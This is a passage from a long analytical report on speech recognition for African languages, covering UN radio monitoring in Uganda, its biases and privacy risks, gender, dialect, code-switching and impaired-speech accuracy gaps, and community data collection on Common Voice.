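2.37 billion × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 23,700 wrong payments a quarter

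The three percentages are invented, but the calculation shows where a designer has some control. Reading the amount back removes 90% of the errors in this example, provided the synthetic voice is clear enough for the customer to notice them. Having the customer type the amount would avoid this kind of error, though people also make mistakes when typing.

### Pressure to use English or French

People who speak two languages can often get around a poor speech recogniser by switching to the language it handles better. They get the service, but they use their own language less, and companies probably collect less data in it, since any recordings they keep will be in English or French. That leaves less Luganda or Wolof speech for training the next recogniser.

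This pressure is well documented in schools and government, where it existed long before speech technology. Ugandan pupils have to work in English from Primary 4. Afrobarometer's *Ugandans Embrace Unity in Cultural Diversity* traces English's official status to colonial rule. The government made Kiswahili a second official language in 2022, but Ugandans still rarely speak it, so official status alone doesn't make people change languages quickly.

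Software may add to the pressure, but this is less certain. Semafor's *Researchers work to bridge AI language gap in Africa* (2025) reports, citing Nature, that ChatGPT recognised only 10–20% of requests written in Hausa. A Hausa speaker who also knows English would have had an obvious reason to switch. But the figure is for text, not speech, is more than a year old, and doesn't show how many people switched or whether they minded. Some would have chosen English anyway, for work or out of habit.

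Only people who know a second language can switch to it. In the parts of Mozambique that CLEAR Global describes, most women can't use Portuguese instead, so they go without the service.

### What people already use instead

Many people who can't read, or don't know English, already manage with help from relatives, shopkeepers and health workers, or with recorded messages and keypad menus. Mobile money is the best example. In Uganda's FinScope survey, 64% of adults used it, but only 39% had reached secondary school. So at least 25% of adults, or about six million people, used mobile money with no more than a primary education. The service works through typed numbers, short menus and human agents, without speech recognition.

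Public health campaigns can also reach people without voice services. In Karamoja, where three in four people can't read, 83% of households own a mosquito net, and the government supplied most of the nets. Across Uganda, radio is the most common main source of information for households (38.3%), followed by word of mouth (21.5%). Phone calls are the main source for 14.9%.

Users may even prefer a keypad to speech. *HIV Health Information Access Using Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Sharma Grover et al., 2009) compared the two in Botswana on a health line for people caring for children with HIV. The two versions performed about equally well, but the users, who had little schooling, preferred the keypad. Speech recognisers have improved enormously since then, so the result is weak evidence about performance today. The preference may have lasted longer, because a keypad lets people use the line on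 a crowded minibus without saying "HIV" aloud.

Recorded messages are also easy to extend to small languages. A menu with 50 prompts in each of Uganda's 41 or so indigenous languages needs about 2,050 recordings. At ten seconds each, that is less than six hours of audio for the whole country, whereas training a speech recogniser for one language can take 50 hours of transcribed speech.

These alternatives have limits. A recorded menu covers only the questions its makers expected, and a long one is tedious to listen to. A relative who reads a message aloud learns what it says, and one who makes a payment may learn the secret code. Women in Uganda are less likely than men to be able to read or to own a phone, so they probably need such help more often. The surveys also don't measure how much money or privacy they lose by relying on it.

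ICTworks, a site about technology in poorer countries, published an article arguing that voice-only interfaces often fail small businesses. CLEAR Global, which works on language data and so has an interest in the answer, replied that the fault lies in the data, not the interface. Both explanations could hold for the same shop, since better data would help the software understand the owner but wouldn't stop customers from overhearing her takings. Developers can avoid choosing between speech and keys by building services that accept both.

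### The $100 billion claim

Semafor's article also mentions unnamed research suggesting that AI could "unlock up to $100 billion in annual economic value in Africa", and presents access as a barrier. The most likely source is a 2025 estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that generative AI could be worth up to about $100 billion a year across African industries.

An estimate of that kind covers what companies might gain if they adopted generative AI widely, not what Africans lose because machines don't understand their languages. Speech is only a part of generative AI, and much of the gain could come from work that staff already do in English, French or Arabic, such as writing software or answering customers' emails.

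Estimating how much money better speech recognition would recover requires two numbers, the share of the $100 billion that depends on users who can't be served in a language they already know, and the fraction of that share that better recognition would recover. If these were 20% and 50%, the answer would be $10 billion a year, and if they were 5% and 20%, it would be $1 billion. There is no good evidence for either pair of numbers.

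## Whose views reach officials when machines listen to the radio?

In rural Uganda, people who want to report a flood or complain about a clinic often phone a radio talk show. Few of them are online, so officials who follow public opinion through social media won't hear from them. In the mid-2010s, the United Nations' data lab in Kampala began building software to search the broadcasts. The software let a small team follow far more stations than people could by ear. But most of the callers were men, and there is little evidence that what they said changed any decisions.

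Quinn and Hidalgo-Sanchis estimated in *Using Machine Learning to Analyse Radio Content in Uganda* (2017) that Ugandan radio stations broadcast 7.5 million words a day, about 80 times as many as the national daily newspapers print. On an average day, 20,000 to 25,000 people give opinions or reports on air, according to *Experimenting with Big Data and Artificial Intelligence to Support Peace and Security* (Hidalgo-Sanchis, 2018).

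### From the studio to the ministry

The UN system worked in five steps:

1. Small, cheap computers with radio receivers recorded several stations at once, first in Kampala and later in the north and north-east.
2. Software removed the music, which fills about half of the airtime.
3. A speech recogniser turned the remaining audio into text, and a filter searched it for keywords on a chosen topic.
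4. Analysts listened to the original audio of each match, discarded the irrelevant ones, translated the rest into English and labelled them by subject and type of speaker.
5. The results went into a searchable database, from which the UN prepared findings for ministries and aid agencies.

The first four steps took 8 to 24 hours. For a few keywords and stations, the team could cut that to ten minutes.

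Each filter had three lists of words. To pass the health care filter, a broadcast had to contain *omusawo* ("doctor") or *eddagala* ("medicine"). The word *obulamu* ("health" or "life") counted as extra evidence. The filter rejected any broadcast containing *okulya obulamu* (literally "eating life"), because the phrase means enjoying oneself.

About 96% of the 80,166 matches that analysts had checked by the time of the 2017 report were irrelevant, so they listened to roughly 25 clips to find one they wanted. Adverts made up 23% of the matches. In other cases the recogniser got a word wrong, or correctly identified a word that the speaker was using in a different sense, as in "a flood of accusations". The Acholi phrase for "refugee" literally means "runners of problems", so a search for refugees also found discussions of athletes.

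### Transcribing everything or listening for a few words

The first recognisers were trained on very little speech. In *Radio-browsing for Developmental Monitoring in Uganda*, Menon, Saeb and colleagues (2017) used nine hours of transcribed speech for Luganda and nine for Acholi. For Ugandan English they used 23 hours, mostly of South African news. Their lowest word error rates were 52% for Luganda, 58% for Acholi and 39% for English. Quinn and Hidalgo-Sanchis instead reported better results for Acholi, with about 60% of words correct, than for Luganda, with about 50%.

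A keyword search can work even when the recogniser gets half the words wrong, partly because it keeps a network of possible words, with a probability for each, instead of a single transcript. The search flags a keyword wherever its probability passes a threshold. A lower threshold finds more real mentions but produces more false alarms.

Repetition helps too. If the software detects each mention of a keyword with probability *r*, and people say it *n* times, the chance of finding the discussion is

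P(found) = 1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With *r* at 50%, the software would find 97% of discussions that mention cholera five times, but only half of the callers who mention it once. The true gap is probably smaller, because software that misrecognises a voice once is likely to do so again. This favours long studio discussions over passing remarks. Yet Menon's team found eyewitness accounts on small community stations especially valuable, and many of those are brief.

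The team also ran the system on more than 5,500 hours of radio. The error rate for keywords was 50–60% in Luganda, 40–50% in Acholi and 30–40% in Ugandan English. UN staff considered this good enough. They found the Luganda and Acholi results more useful than the English ones despite their higher error rates, because people spoke more freely in their own languages.

The first Luganda recogniser was built with nine hours of transcribed speech, which takes too long to produce when a disaster strikes where people speak a different language. Keyword spotting, which detects particular words in audio, can work without any transcription. In *Feature learning for efficient ASR-free keyword spotting in low-resource languages*, Van der Westhuizen, Kamper and colleagues (2021) used 603 recordings of 18 Luganda keywords, about 13 minutes in total, or around a fortieth of the labelled speech used for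 the first recogniser.

Their software slides each recorded keyword along a broadcast, stretching or squeezing it to allow for faster or slower speech, and scores how closely the two match. This method is too slow for continuous use because it compares every recording with the broadcast at intervals of a few hundredths of a second. So the team ran it once on 5.6 hours of untranscribed radio and trained a neural network to predict the scores. The network did almost as well and was about a thousand times faster.

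Hidalgo-Sanchis reports that the UN's own low-data keyword spotter was less accurate than full transcription because it couldn't use the surrounding words as clues. Such a spotter also needs new recordings for each new keyword, whereas analysts can search existing transcripts for topics nobody had thought of when the broadcasts were transcribed.

Some teams tried to keep full transcription while using less data. In *Very Low Resource Radio Browsing for Agile Developmental and Humanitarian Monitoring*, Saeb, Menon and colleagues (2017) built a system with 12 minutes of transcribed speech in the target language, supplemented by speech from other languages. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Humanitarian Applications in Somali* (2018) describes a Somali version that used about an hour and a half of transcribed speech.

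### Listening for crop pests

Uganda's crop experts survey diseases about once a year, stopping about every 10 kilometres along the main roads. Farmers may wait weeks or months to learn what has attacked their plants. Akera, Nakatumba-Nabende and colleagues (*Keyword Spotter Model for Crop Pest and Disease Monitoring*, 2019) hoped to get earlier warnings from radio talk shows. They collected 193 farming terms from Luganda broadcasts and a newspaper, and more than 35 people recorded the terms on phones and laptops. In one show about the fall armyworm, a maize pest, the word *kasooli* ("maize") came up 35 times, so keyword-spotting software would have had many chances to detect the topic.

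Their best model identified ten of the keywords with 93% accuracy, but only in separate recordings of single words. It had to label every clip as one of the ten, with no option for "none of these", which would be the right answer for nearly all of a real broadcast. The result therefore doesn't show that the model would have found an outbreak. The team reports using 28,792 clips for the ten words, although it collected an average of about ten recordings per keyword, and it doesn't explain the difference. If many of the clips were altered copies of the same recordings, the model may have been trained on near-duplicates of the test clips.

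### Did anyone act on what the UN heard?

Quinn and Hidalgo-Sanchis describe five pilot studies, run with government bodies, UN agencies and charities in 2016 and 2017:

| Subject | What the team found |
|---|---|
| Refugees from South Sudan | Wide acceptance at first, with worries about disease, farmland and firewood |
| Small local disasters | Many detailed reports from the north, but only 36% of reports gave a location and 18% the size of the losses |
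| Health services | Many complaints about poor facilities, missing medicines and staff misconduct |
| Malaria | Too few discussions to draw a conclusion |
| A charity's campaign song | The software found 23 of 34 plays, with no false alarms |

The malaria pilot shows why it is risky to treat silence on the radio as good news. Malaria caused over a quarter of deaths in Uganda at the time, yet the filters found little talk of it. Perhaps people considered it too ordinary to discuss on air. The filters may also have missed some mentions, because Luganda speakers use *omusujja*, "fever", for malaria as well as for other fevers.

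The most promising result came from the refugee study. In August 2016, people on the radio were discussing rumours of cholera in northern refugee settlements two days before the government announced an outbreak. The system's delay was at most a day, so it could have given health officials some warning. But the report doesn't mention anyone receiving a warning or acting on it, and it gives no count of false rumours. It doesn't record any decisions being changed in the other pilots either.

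The claims about COVID-19 are stronger. UN Global Pulse, the UN body that ran the Kampala lab, says in *Radio mining helps Uganda fight COVID misinformation* that its reports to the Ugandan health ministry raised public trust and, through it, vaccination, but admits that no precise measures of the impact exist. In *Using data to fight COVID-19 misinformation in Africa*, it says similar reports helped the World Health Organization (WHO) refine its messages. If so, the reports changed a decision, but the page doesn't give an example of a message before and after, and the only account comes from the organisation that built the tool.

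### Makerere's COVID-19 test

Mukiibi's team at Makerere University tested whether its Luganda radio recogniser could find talk of COVID-19. Linguists picked 112 ten-second clips with one of five keywords, such as *ekirwadde* ("disease"), and 122 with none. The team then tried "boosting" the keywords, which means raising their weight so that the recogniser is more likely to output them instead of similar-sounding words.

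| | Without boosting | With boosting |
|---|---|---|
| Clips with a keyword: found | 91 | 98 |
| Clips with a keyword: missed | 21 | 14 |
| Clips without a keyword: false alarms | 0 | 6 |

Recall is the share of real mentions that the system finds. Mukiibi and colleagues report that boosting raised it from 0.81 to 0.89, but their counts give 0.875 (98 of 112). They report precision, the share of matches that are real, as 0.99 with boosting, but the counts give 0.94 (98 of 104). With these corrections, the F-score, which combines recall and precision, rises only from 0.90 to 0.91.

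All six false alarms came from one word, *kolona* ("corona"). Boosting only the other four words would have found four more clips than no boosting, without adding false alarms. Even this result may be optimistic, because the team tried different boosting strengths on the test clips themselves.

About half of the test clips contained a keyword, which would be unusual on live radio. If only one clip in 100 did, then in 10,000 clips (about 28 hours of radio) the boosted system would find about 88 of the 100 real mentions and raise about 490 false alarms (9,900 × 6/122). Only 15% of its matches would be real. The system without boosting would raise some false alarms too, even though it raised none in the test. If its true false-alarm rate were 1%, it would still have a 29% chance of raising none in the 122 clips without a keyword.

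*Feature exploration for almost zero-resource ASR-free keyword spotting* (2018) treats a high rate of false alarms as acceptable because analysts can remove them by listening. But analysts never hear the clips that the system misses. Keyword spotting also misses people who describe an illness without naming it, such as a mother who says her child is struggling to breathe. New words also cause errors. Some of the recognisers that UN Global Pulse used during the pandemic didn't have "COVID" in their vocabulary and wrote "clover" or "covet" instead.

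Boosting can also damage the rest of a transcript. In the clip about the cough, it restored the missing word *ekifuba* ("cough") but turned the next word, *tulina* ("we have"), into a string of loose letters. An analyst who listened to the audio would understand the sentence, but a program that counted topics from the text might miss its topic.

### Who calls in

Men take part in Ugandan talk shows much more often than women, and middle-aged and elderly men more often than the young, according to Quinn and Hidalgo-Sanchis. Unless the station calls back, callers pay for the call, which discourages the poorest. Pollsters can correct a sample by giving more weight to under-represented groups, but that isn't possible here because callers rarely reveal their background.

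In Makerere's later study of the 2022 Ebola outbreak, *Machine Learning Analysis of Radio Data to Uncover Community Perceptions* (2024), Nakatumba-Nabende, Mukiibi and colleagues searched three months of Luganda and English broadcasts from six stations. They found 80 conversations with listeners who had called in, compared with 255 government adverts and 188 conversations with government officials. Men accounted for 76% of community contributions.

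This affected which problems came up, because only women raised domestic violence during lockdowns and abuses by police enforcing the restrictions. Women also led the discussions of food shortages. The keyword list contained no words for violence or police, so analysts probably heard the complaints about them only because the speakers also used a listed word related to the outbreak, such as *omuggalo* ("lockdown").

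The choice of programmes also affects whose views reach officials. Women in the Ebola study spoke mostly in interviews with news journalists. By 2018, the UN team had excluded news programmes from its analysis to save computing time and improve accuracy, keeping call-in shows and studio discussions. If women also spoke mostly in news interviews at that time, the exclusion removed some of the airtime in which they were most likely to speak. The recogniser also made more errors with women's voices than with men's.

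The UN team replies that every source has biases. Surveys collect answers only to the questions they include, and social media leaves out most poor rural households. Hidalgo-Sanchis adds that an early-warning system needs alerts, not percentages. That is a good defence of the search for reports of cholera, since one caller's report is worth checking whoever the caller is. It is a much weaker defence of the studies of attitudes to refugees and health services, where the share of people who hold a view matters.

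### Consent and surveillance

People who phone a talk show agree to be heard by its listeners that day, but not necessarily to have a machine record and search what they say. In KPBS's *Turn On, Tune In, Transcribe* (2016), the Ugandan journalist Lindsey Kukunda points out that callers may change their minds while the digital record remains. She argues that removing names may not protect callers much, because in a country as small as Uganda someone may recognise their voices. She also raises the question of copyright, which later limited how much of its radio archive Makerere could publish.

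The UN answers that the shows are public, and its rules require consent only "where appropriate". Callers apparently had no way to opt out. The lab promised to discard irrelevant recordings, keep the raw data on a secure server and publish trends rather than individual opinions. These measures reduce the risk, but the lab's reports also include translated remarks with the month, region and type of speaker, and van der Westhuizen and colleagues direct readers to a public website with examples of broadcasts. The UN says it vetted any audio it used as an example.

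The same software could find a government's critics if someone changed the keywords. Some of what the UN recorded was politically sensitive, including an on-air claim that doctors turned away patients who had "voted badly". Security services could already listen to the radio, but following dozens of stations would take many people. Hidalgo-Sanchis reports that an analyst using the UN tool could follow more than ten stations at once, instead of one. The equipment is cheap, and the researchers have published their methods.

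Governments can also have defensible reasons to monitor radio. *Multilingual acoustic word embeddings for zero-resource languages* (2024) cites the stations that spread propaganda during the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, and proposes keyword spotting to help authorities respond to hate speech. But acting on keywords alone is dangerous. In the paper's own example, a search for "blood" finds both a call to kill people and a report on a blood donor. Following up the wrong clip is a more serious mistake for police, who may arrest an innocent caller, than for an aid agency, which wastes an analyst's time.

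The UN's safeguard is a rule that it will use the data only for purposes that fit its mandate, but the rule doesn't bind a ministry or company that builds its own version. None of the critics or researchers cites a case of anyone using such a system against callers in Uganda. Even without such a case, harm could come if people stopped calling because they believed someone was keeping a record. Searching radio broadcasts also misses views that people are afraid to express on air. Jeff Wokulira Ssebaggala, head of the internet-freedom group Unwanted Witness, told the same reporter in 2016 that stations already censored themselves for fear of government reprisals.

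### What became of the systems

According to the people who built it, the UN tool went from a prototype in 2016 to regular use in Uganda. The Somali paper described the tool as in constant use in 2018. A follow-up, *Improved low-resource Somali speech recognition by semi-supervised acoustic and language model training* (2019), described it as successfully deployed, and van der Westhuizen's team described it as actively supporting relief programmes in 2021. In 2018 the lab added QataLog, a program for searching radio and social media together.

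During the pandemic, a partnership with the WHO extended the work beyond Uganda. UNRIC's *New social listening radio tool to aid in COVID-19 infodemic response* announced the partnership as covering the whole continent. The work was still running when omicron appeared in late 2021. It isn't clear from these accounts whether the UN still monitors Ugandan radio.

Makerere's researchers continued the work with better models. In a check on 7.5 hours of radio from the Ebola study, their recogniser found at least 84 of 89 keyword mentions, although its word error rate on radio was still 47%. They published the results in September 2024, nearly two years after the broadcasts, with advice for officials on vaccine campaigns and on getting more women on air. They don't report that any official has acted on the advice.

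## Who is misheard even in a language that has data?

Makerere's first speech recogniser for Luganda radio got 53.5% of men's words wrong and 70.6% of women's. Its training data had nine times as much speech from men as from women. That imbalance may explain the gap, but balancing the training speech hasn't reliably closed gender gaps in experiments with other African languages, and some models recognise women better than men. The evidence of exclusion is stronger for people with impaired speech and people who mix languages. There are hardly any measurements for older and rural Luganda speakers.

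### The Luganda gender test

Mukiibi and colleagues had five people listen to all 82.7 hours of the radio used for training. The listeners counted 67.8 hours of men speaking, 7.5 hours of women and 7.4 hours of both. For the test, linguists picked 14 minutes of men and 14 minutes of women from new recordings of studio discussions, so poor phone lines probably don't explain the gap.

The imbalance began on air. Men dominate Ugandan talk shows, and a team that transcribes broadcasts as they come gets the same mix of voices. A radio monitor built on such a recogniser can then shrink women's share again. In Makerere's Ebola study, for example, men made 76% of the community contributions. Suppose the first recogniser had processed them, and had caught a keyword about as often as any other word (46.5% of the time for men and 29.4% for women). Women's share of the detected mentions would have fallen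 from 24% to

0.24 × 0.294 / (0.24 × 0.294 + 0.76 × 0.465) ≈ 17%

The Ebola study used a later recogniser that missed few keywords, so the real loss was probably much smaller.

Fourteen minutes of radio contain about 1,800 words, judging by the team's other test recordings. With that many words, a 17-point gap is too large to be an accident of which words came up. The number of speakers is a bigger worry, and the paper doesn't give it. If error rates vary between speakers with a standard deviation of *s*, and each group has *n* speakers, chance alone can easily produce a gap of up to about

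2*s* √(2/*n*)

If *s* is 15 points, which is a guess, this comes to 19 points with five speakers per group and 9 points with twenty. A few women whose speech is unusually hard to recognize could therefore account for the whole result.

Mukiibi's team attributes the gender gap to the training data, but it never trained a recogniser on balanced data for comparison. It tested for the gap only in the first version of the recogniser. The final version was also trained on Common Voice, where women contributed 39.2% of the Luganda speech, men 33.5% and anonymous speakers the rest. The added data may have narrowed the gap.

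### Training on equal amounts of men's and women's speech

The most direct test of gender-balanced data comes from the University of Cape Town. In *Investigating the Impact of Multilingual Pre-trained Speech Models on Gender Bias*, Sikasote, Suleman and Buys fine-tuned MMS and Whisper on men's speech, women's speech or equal amounts of both, in Swahili and two languages of Zambia, Bemba and Nyanja (known in Malawi as Chichewa). In Nyanja and Swahili, every fine-tuned version of MMS recognised women's speech better than men's, even the one trained only on men's speech. The Swahili gap was relatively large in the versions trained on balanced speech. Adding more balanced speech made no consistent difference to the gap.

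Whisper's results were less uniform. It transcribed women more accurately in read speech but men more accurately in Bemba conversation, as Sikasote reports in *Adapter-based Debiasing of Pre-trained Speech Recognition Models for Low Resource Languages*.

The Cape Town team concludes that a gender gap in a pretrained model carries over after fine-tuning. In Nyanja and Swahili, MMS had a wider gap before fine-tuning than after, whichever voices the team used. Makerere's explanation could still be right for its own recogniser, which had much less pretraining and so probably depended more on the mix of voices on the radio.

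One weakness of the Cape Town tests is that men and women read different sentences, so one group may have had easier ones. The same researchers tried to fix this in *AfriBED* (Sikasote, Suleman and Buys, 2026). They had 1,000 English sentences translated into Bemba and Nyanja, and assigned the same sentences to men and women, and to native and non-native speakers. These are the character error rates (CERs) of a 300-million-parameter MMS model after fine-tuning on 25 to 28 hours of each language:

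| Speakers | Bemba | Nyanja |
|---|---|---|
| Native men | 20.2% | 29.4% |
| Native women | 21.3% | 28.5% |
| Non-native men | 21.8% | 49.3% |
| Non-native women | 23.4% | 42.6% |

Sikasote and colleagues read their results as a small bias against women in Bemba and a larger one against men in Nyanja. But native men and women differ by less than a point in Nyanja, so most of the male disadvantage comes from the non-native men. Their clips average 13 seconds, compared with about 10 for the other Nyanja groups, which suggests hesitant reading or more silence and noise. The team suspects that background noise caused the high Nyanja error rates. The comparison is also less exact than planned, because some sentences in the full collection are missing a reading from at least one group.

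Every model did worse on non-native speakers in both languages. This could matter greatly for Luganda because nearly half of its speakers learned it as a second language, but none of the published Luganda tests scores them separately.

Gender gaps depend heavily on the test. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) reports that Whisper-small's word error rates (WERs) on English speech were 18.3% and 17.5% for the two genders on Common Voice, but 8.5% and 15.3% on a dataset with more controlled prompts. In *Twists, Humps, and Pebbles*, Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues compared two models across 19 languages and found that the favoured gender changed with the language and the model.

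One African study, *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Okocha and Grant, 2026), found almost no gap between men and women who mixed English and Yoruba, with average word error rates of 68.9% for men and 68.4% for women. But the systems got about 99% of the Yoruba words wrong for both groups, which left almost no room for a gap in Yoruba.

### Older and rural speakers

Young adults supply most of the donated Luganda speech. Mukiibi and colleagues report that, among Common Voice contributions with a known age, 88% came from people aged 19 to 39 and 4% from people in their fifties, the oldest group in their breakdown. Nakatumba-Nabende and colleagues report that under 2% of contributors were aged 60 to 69.

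Uganda has a very young population, so we should partly expect a low share of older speakers. But a recogniser needs a certain amount of older speech however few older people there are. If people in their sixties had recorded 2% of the 300 hours, they would have contributed only six hours. Talk-show callers are often middle-aged or elderly men, so a radio recogniser trained on Common Voice has to transcribe people much older than most speakers in its training data. Nobody seems to have published an error rate for these callers.

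The evidence on rural speech is equally limited. AfriBED doesn't provide it, because its readers were students at the University of Zambia. In the survey that preceded the recordings, all the students were aged 18 to 25 and more than 70% came from the Lusaka region. Rural speakers may use different words, have less practice at reading aloud or call from noisier places, and each problem would need a different remedy.

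### Regional dialects

In *Voices Unheard*, Ahia, Aremu and colleagues (2024) measured how dialect affects speech recognition in Yoruba. They had translators put 1,506 standard Yoruba sentences into regional dialects, then recorded four speakers each of standard Yoruba, Ifè and Ìlàje in a soundproof booth. Even very common words differ between the dialects. For example, "they" is *awon* in standard Yoruba, *ighon* in Ifè and *aghan* in Ìlàje (accent marks omitted).

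MMS, the best of the three models tested, had a word error rate of 72.5% on standard Yoruba, 85.4% on Ifè and 83.8% on Ìlàje. Fine-tuning on about 800 sentences per dialect, or less than two hours of speech, lowered error rates by about 20 points on average, a large improvement for so little speech. With only four speakers per dialect, the same voices probably appear in both the training and test data, so the gain might be smaller for new speakers. Nobody has published a comparable dialect test for Luganda.

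### People who mix languages

Many Ugandans switch between Luganda and English within a sentence. *AfriSwitch* (Ashungafac, Awobade and Olatunji, 2026) contains 61 hours of such speech in 16 languages and varieties, taken from YouTube videos and podcasts. The Luganda part has 362 clips, totalling about 73 minutes, with an average of four switches per clip.

To describe how evenly speakers mix languages, the team uses a code-mixing index:

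CMI = 100 × (1 − *w*<sub>max</sub>/*n*)

Here *n* is the number of words, leaving out any that belong to no particular language, and *w*<sub>max</sub> is the number in the main language. A 12-word sentence with nine Luganda words and three English ones scores 25, close to the average of 25.6 for the Luganda clips. These are the word error rates:

| System | Luganda | Average of 12 languages |
|---|---|---|
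| Sahara v2.5 | 43.9% | 35.9% |
| Omnilingual LLM, 7 billion | 85.3% | 51.5% |
| Sahara v2 | 90.0% | 59.9% |
| ElevenLabs | 90.7% | 56.5% |
| Gemini 3.6 | 96.0% | 55.1% |

Luganda was the hardest of the 12 languages for every system except Sahara v2.5. Sahara v2 and Omnilingual both scored below 40% on Luganda in earlier tests. Some of the difference must come from the recordings, since the team didn't compare mixed and unmixed speech from the same people. Each system also received the main language of every clip in advance, which made the test easier.

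The improvement from Sahara v2 to v2.5 suggests developers can do a lot to improve recognition of mixed speech. But Intron is again testing its own product, and the researchers don't say whether v2.5 was trained on similar podcasts. They say v2.5 has the lowest error rate in ten of the 12 languages, but their results show nine. In Luganda, v2.5 leads by over 40 points, which is too much for a small bias in the test to explain.

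Word error rate can hide the worst failures. In one Swahili clip, a builder talks about "plaster work", and Omnilingual left the phrase out all three times. The rest of the transcript was fluent Swahili, so a reader would have no reason to suspect that the subject of the conversation was missing.

Okocha and Grant found the opposite problem in speech that mixes English and Yoruba. Eight of the 11 systems they tested produced usable transcripts, and those eight got roughly two-thirds of the English words right but less than 4% of the Yoruba ones. Some of these systems, such as Nvidia's Parakeet, are English recognisers. Errors rose from about 42% in mostly English clips to 83% in mostly Yoruba ones, so the people who used the least English were misheard most.

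Training on each language separately may not be enough for recognizing speech that mixes languages. In an experiment by Ugan and colleagues, cited by Okocha and Grant, it lowered the overall error rate on mixed speech but made recognition of the switched words worse. Training on mixed speech looks more promising. Ògúnremí, Manning and Jurafsky fine-tuned pretrained models on mixed speech and reduced error rates by up to 20 points in four South African languages, according to Ashungafac and colleagues.

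### Impaired speech in Akan

In *A Cookbook for Community-driven Data Collection of Impaired Speech in Low-Resource Languages*, Salihs, Wiafe and colleagues (2025) recorded 57 Akan speakers with impaired speech in Ghana. Fifty-three had cerebral palsy, a condition that affects muscle control and can make speech slow and slurred. Three stammered, repeating sounds or getting stuck on them, and one had a cleft palate. Speech therapists helped recruit the speakers in four towns and cities.

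The researchers gave each participant 300 pictures to describe and 150 sentences to read. Those who couldn't read could repeat recordings instead. Pictures worked better, because many people struggled to read or repeat a sentence exactly. Recording in person also worked better than recording online. The team had expected participants to manage the app by themselves, but ended up assigning one helper to each person with cerebral palsy. These participants needed about four hours, with breaks, to produce half an hour of recordings.

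Salihs's team trained Whisper-small on about 100 hours of ordinary Akan speech. The model's word error rate was 29.3% on ordinary speech, but the median for 11 speakers with impaired speech was 84.6%. After the team fine-tuned the model on 6,938 clips from 38 other participants, every test speaker's error rate fell, by 7% to 48% in relative terms. The median was still about 70%, a level at which the transcripts would rarely be useful.

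| Severity | Test speakers | WER before | WER after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 3 | 68–92% | 51–78% |
| Moderate | 5 | 80–92% | 47–85% |
| Severe | 3 | 81–91% | 68–71% |

Severity predicts recognition accuracy poorly. One mildly affected speaker had a WER of 78%, worse than all three severe cases. When the team checked this person's clips, it found background noise and transcripts that left out repetitions or corrected the speaker's words. The test excluded people with the most severe impairments, so it may overestimate how well recognition would work for everyone. Only three people in the whole project stammered, so the results provide very little evidence about stammering.

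A larger collection has since filled some of these gaps. *Enabling Automatic Disordered Speech Recognition* (Wiafe, Ekpezu and colleagues, 2026) describes 50 hours of transcribed Akan speech, of which 24.5 come from people with cerebral palsy, 19.4 from people who stammer and 5.4 from people with a cleft palate. Only three-quarters of an hour comes from stroke survivors, all of them men.

Wiafe's team had to change its recording app before it could collect this speech. The original version rejected clips with more than three seconds of silence or too many filler sounds, and stopped each recording after 15 to 30 seconds. Those rules keep an ordinary corpus clean, but they would have excluded many of the people this project wanted to record. The new version allows pauses and lets speakers record for up to a minute.

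The transcription rules also had to change. Two experts transcribed each clip independently, writing out stretched words and repetitions as they heard them, and new experts settled any conflicts. They rejected clips they couldn't understand, which helps accuracy but removes more of the speech that is hardest to recognise automatically. The collection still lacks speech from people with the most severe impairments. Speakers were also asked to avoid English where an Akan word exists, so the collection offers little help to someone who both stammers and mixes languages.

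### Balanced collections and separate scores

Luganda now has a collection designed for comparisons between groups. *A Gender-Balanced and Region-Diverse Luganda Speech Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Kagumire, 2025) describes recordings from central, eastern, northern and western Uganda. The collection represents men and women equally within each age group in each region. The paper gives no recognition results, so nobody can yet say whether training on the data narrows any gap. The dataset's labels should at least let developers measure how well a recogniser handles specific groups, such as older women in the north.

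Siminyu and colleagues worked with linguists on a Swahili test set meant to score speech recognisers separately for different groups of speakers (*Corpus development of Kiswahili speech recognition test and evaluation sets*). Without separate scores, a developer can improve the average without noticing that some speakers see no benefit.

Another option is to change the training method. Sikasote plans to attach a small classifier that predicts the speaker's gender, age or native language from the recogniser's internal representations. Training would then adjust the recogniser to make those predictions fail while keeping its transcripts accurate. The method has no published results yet, and it needs recordings with reliable labels for each group.

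Reliable comparisons also need many speakers. Assuming the same 15-point spread between speakers, a study would need about 72 people in each group to distinguish a five-point gap from chance. AfriBED's full Bemba collection has 54 men and 26 women.

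## How do communities collect speech and text, and what goes wrong?

Volunteers recorded 582 hours of Luganda in about the first three years of a campaign that began in 2020. They read sentences aloud on Common Voice, Mozilla's public platform. Some received internet data or small prizes, and others received nothing. The organisers, like those of similar campaigns in Rwanda, Kenya and Tanzania, struggled to find copyright-free sentences, record older people, check the recordings and keep volunteers interested, and most of the remedies involve paying people.

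### How Common Voice works

According to Mozilla, a new language goes through these steps:

1. Someone asks Mozilla to add the language.
2. Volunteers translate the website. It is ready to launch when they have done 75% of the text.
3. Contributors collect sentences of fewer than 15 words. Each one must be in the public domain, and two reviewers must accept it.
4. Volunteers read the sentences aloud and record themselves.
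5. Other volunteers listen to each clip and vote on whether the speaker read the sentence correctly.
6. Mozilla publishes the recordings every three months, and anyone can download them free of charge.

Translation alone can take a long time. In *Building Low-Resource African Language Corpora* (2025), Mbogho, Awuor and colleagues describe adding three Kenyan languages, Kidaw'ida, Kalenjin and Dholuo. For each language, they had to translate over a thousand short pieces of text and invent words for terms such as "database" and "speech recognition" before anyone could record a sentence.

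A clip needs two yes votes to pass, according to Mozilla Common Voice, and two no votes put it in a separate set of rejected clips. Mozilla asks listeners not to reject unfamiliar accents, but some do. Suppose that voting stops when either side has two votes, and that each listener independently approves a correctly read clip with probability *q*. The chance that it passes is

P(accepted) = *q*<sup>2</sup> + 2*q*<sup>2</sup>(1 − *q*) = *q*<sup>2</sup>(3 − 2*q*)

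A clip passes if the first two listeners approve it, or if they disagree and a third approves it. If 95% of listeners would approve a good clip in a familiar accent, over 99% of such clips pass. If only 70% would approve one in an unfamiliar accent, about 78% pass, so the vote rejects more than a fifth of the good recordings in that accent. The organisers respond by writing clearer rules for listeners and training them on dialects.

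### The Luganda campaign

Luganda joined Common Voice in September 2020. Nakatumba-Nabende and colleagues, who ran the campaign from Makerere University, began with student groups and the Association of Luganda Language Teachers, whose members met in person to record and check clips. When the COVID-19 lockdown stopped the meetings, they continued online, and the team gave them prepaid mobile data every week. Each month it also gave cash to the three people who recorded the most, the three who checked the most and the three best recruiters.

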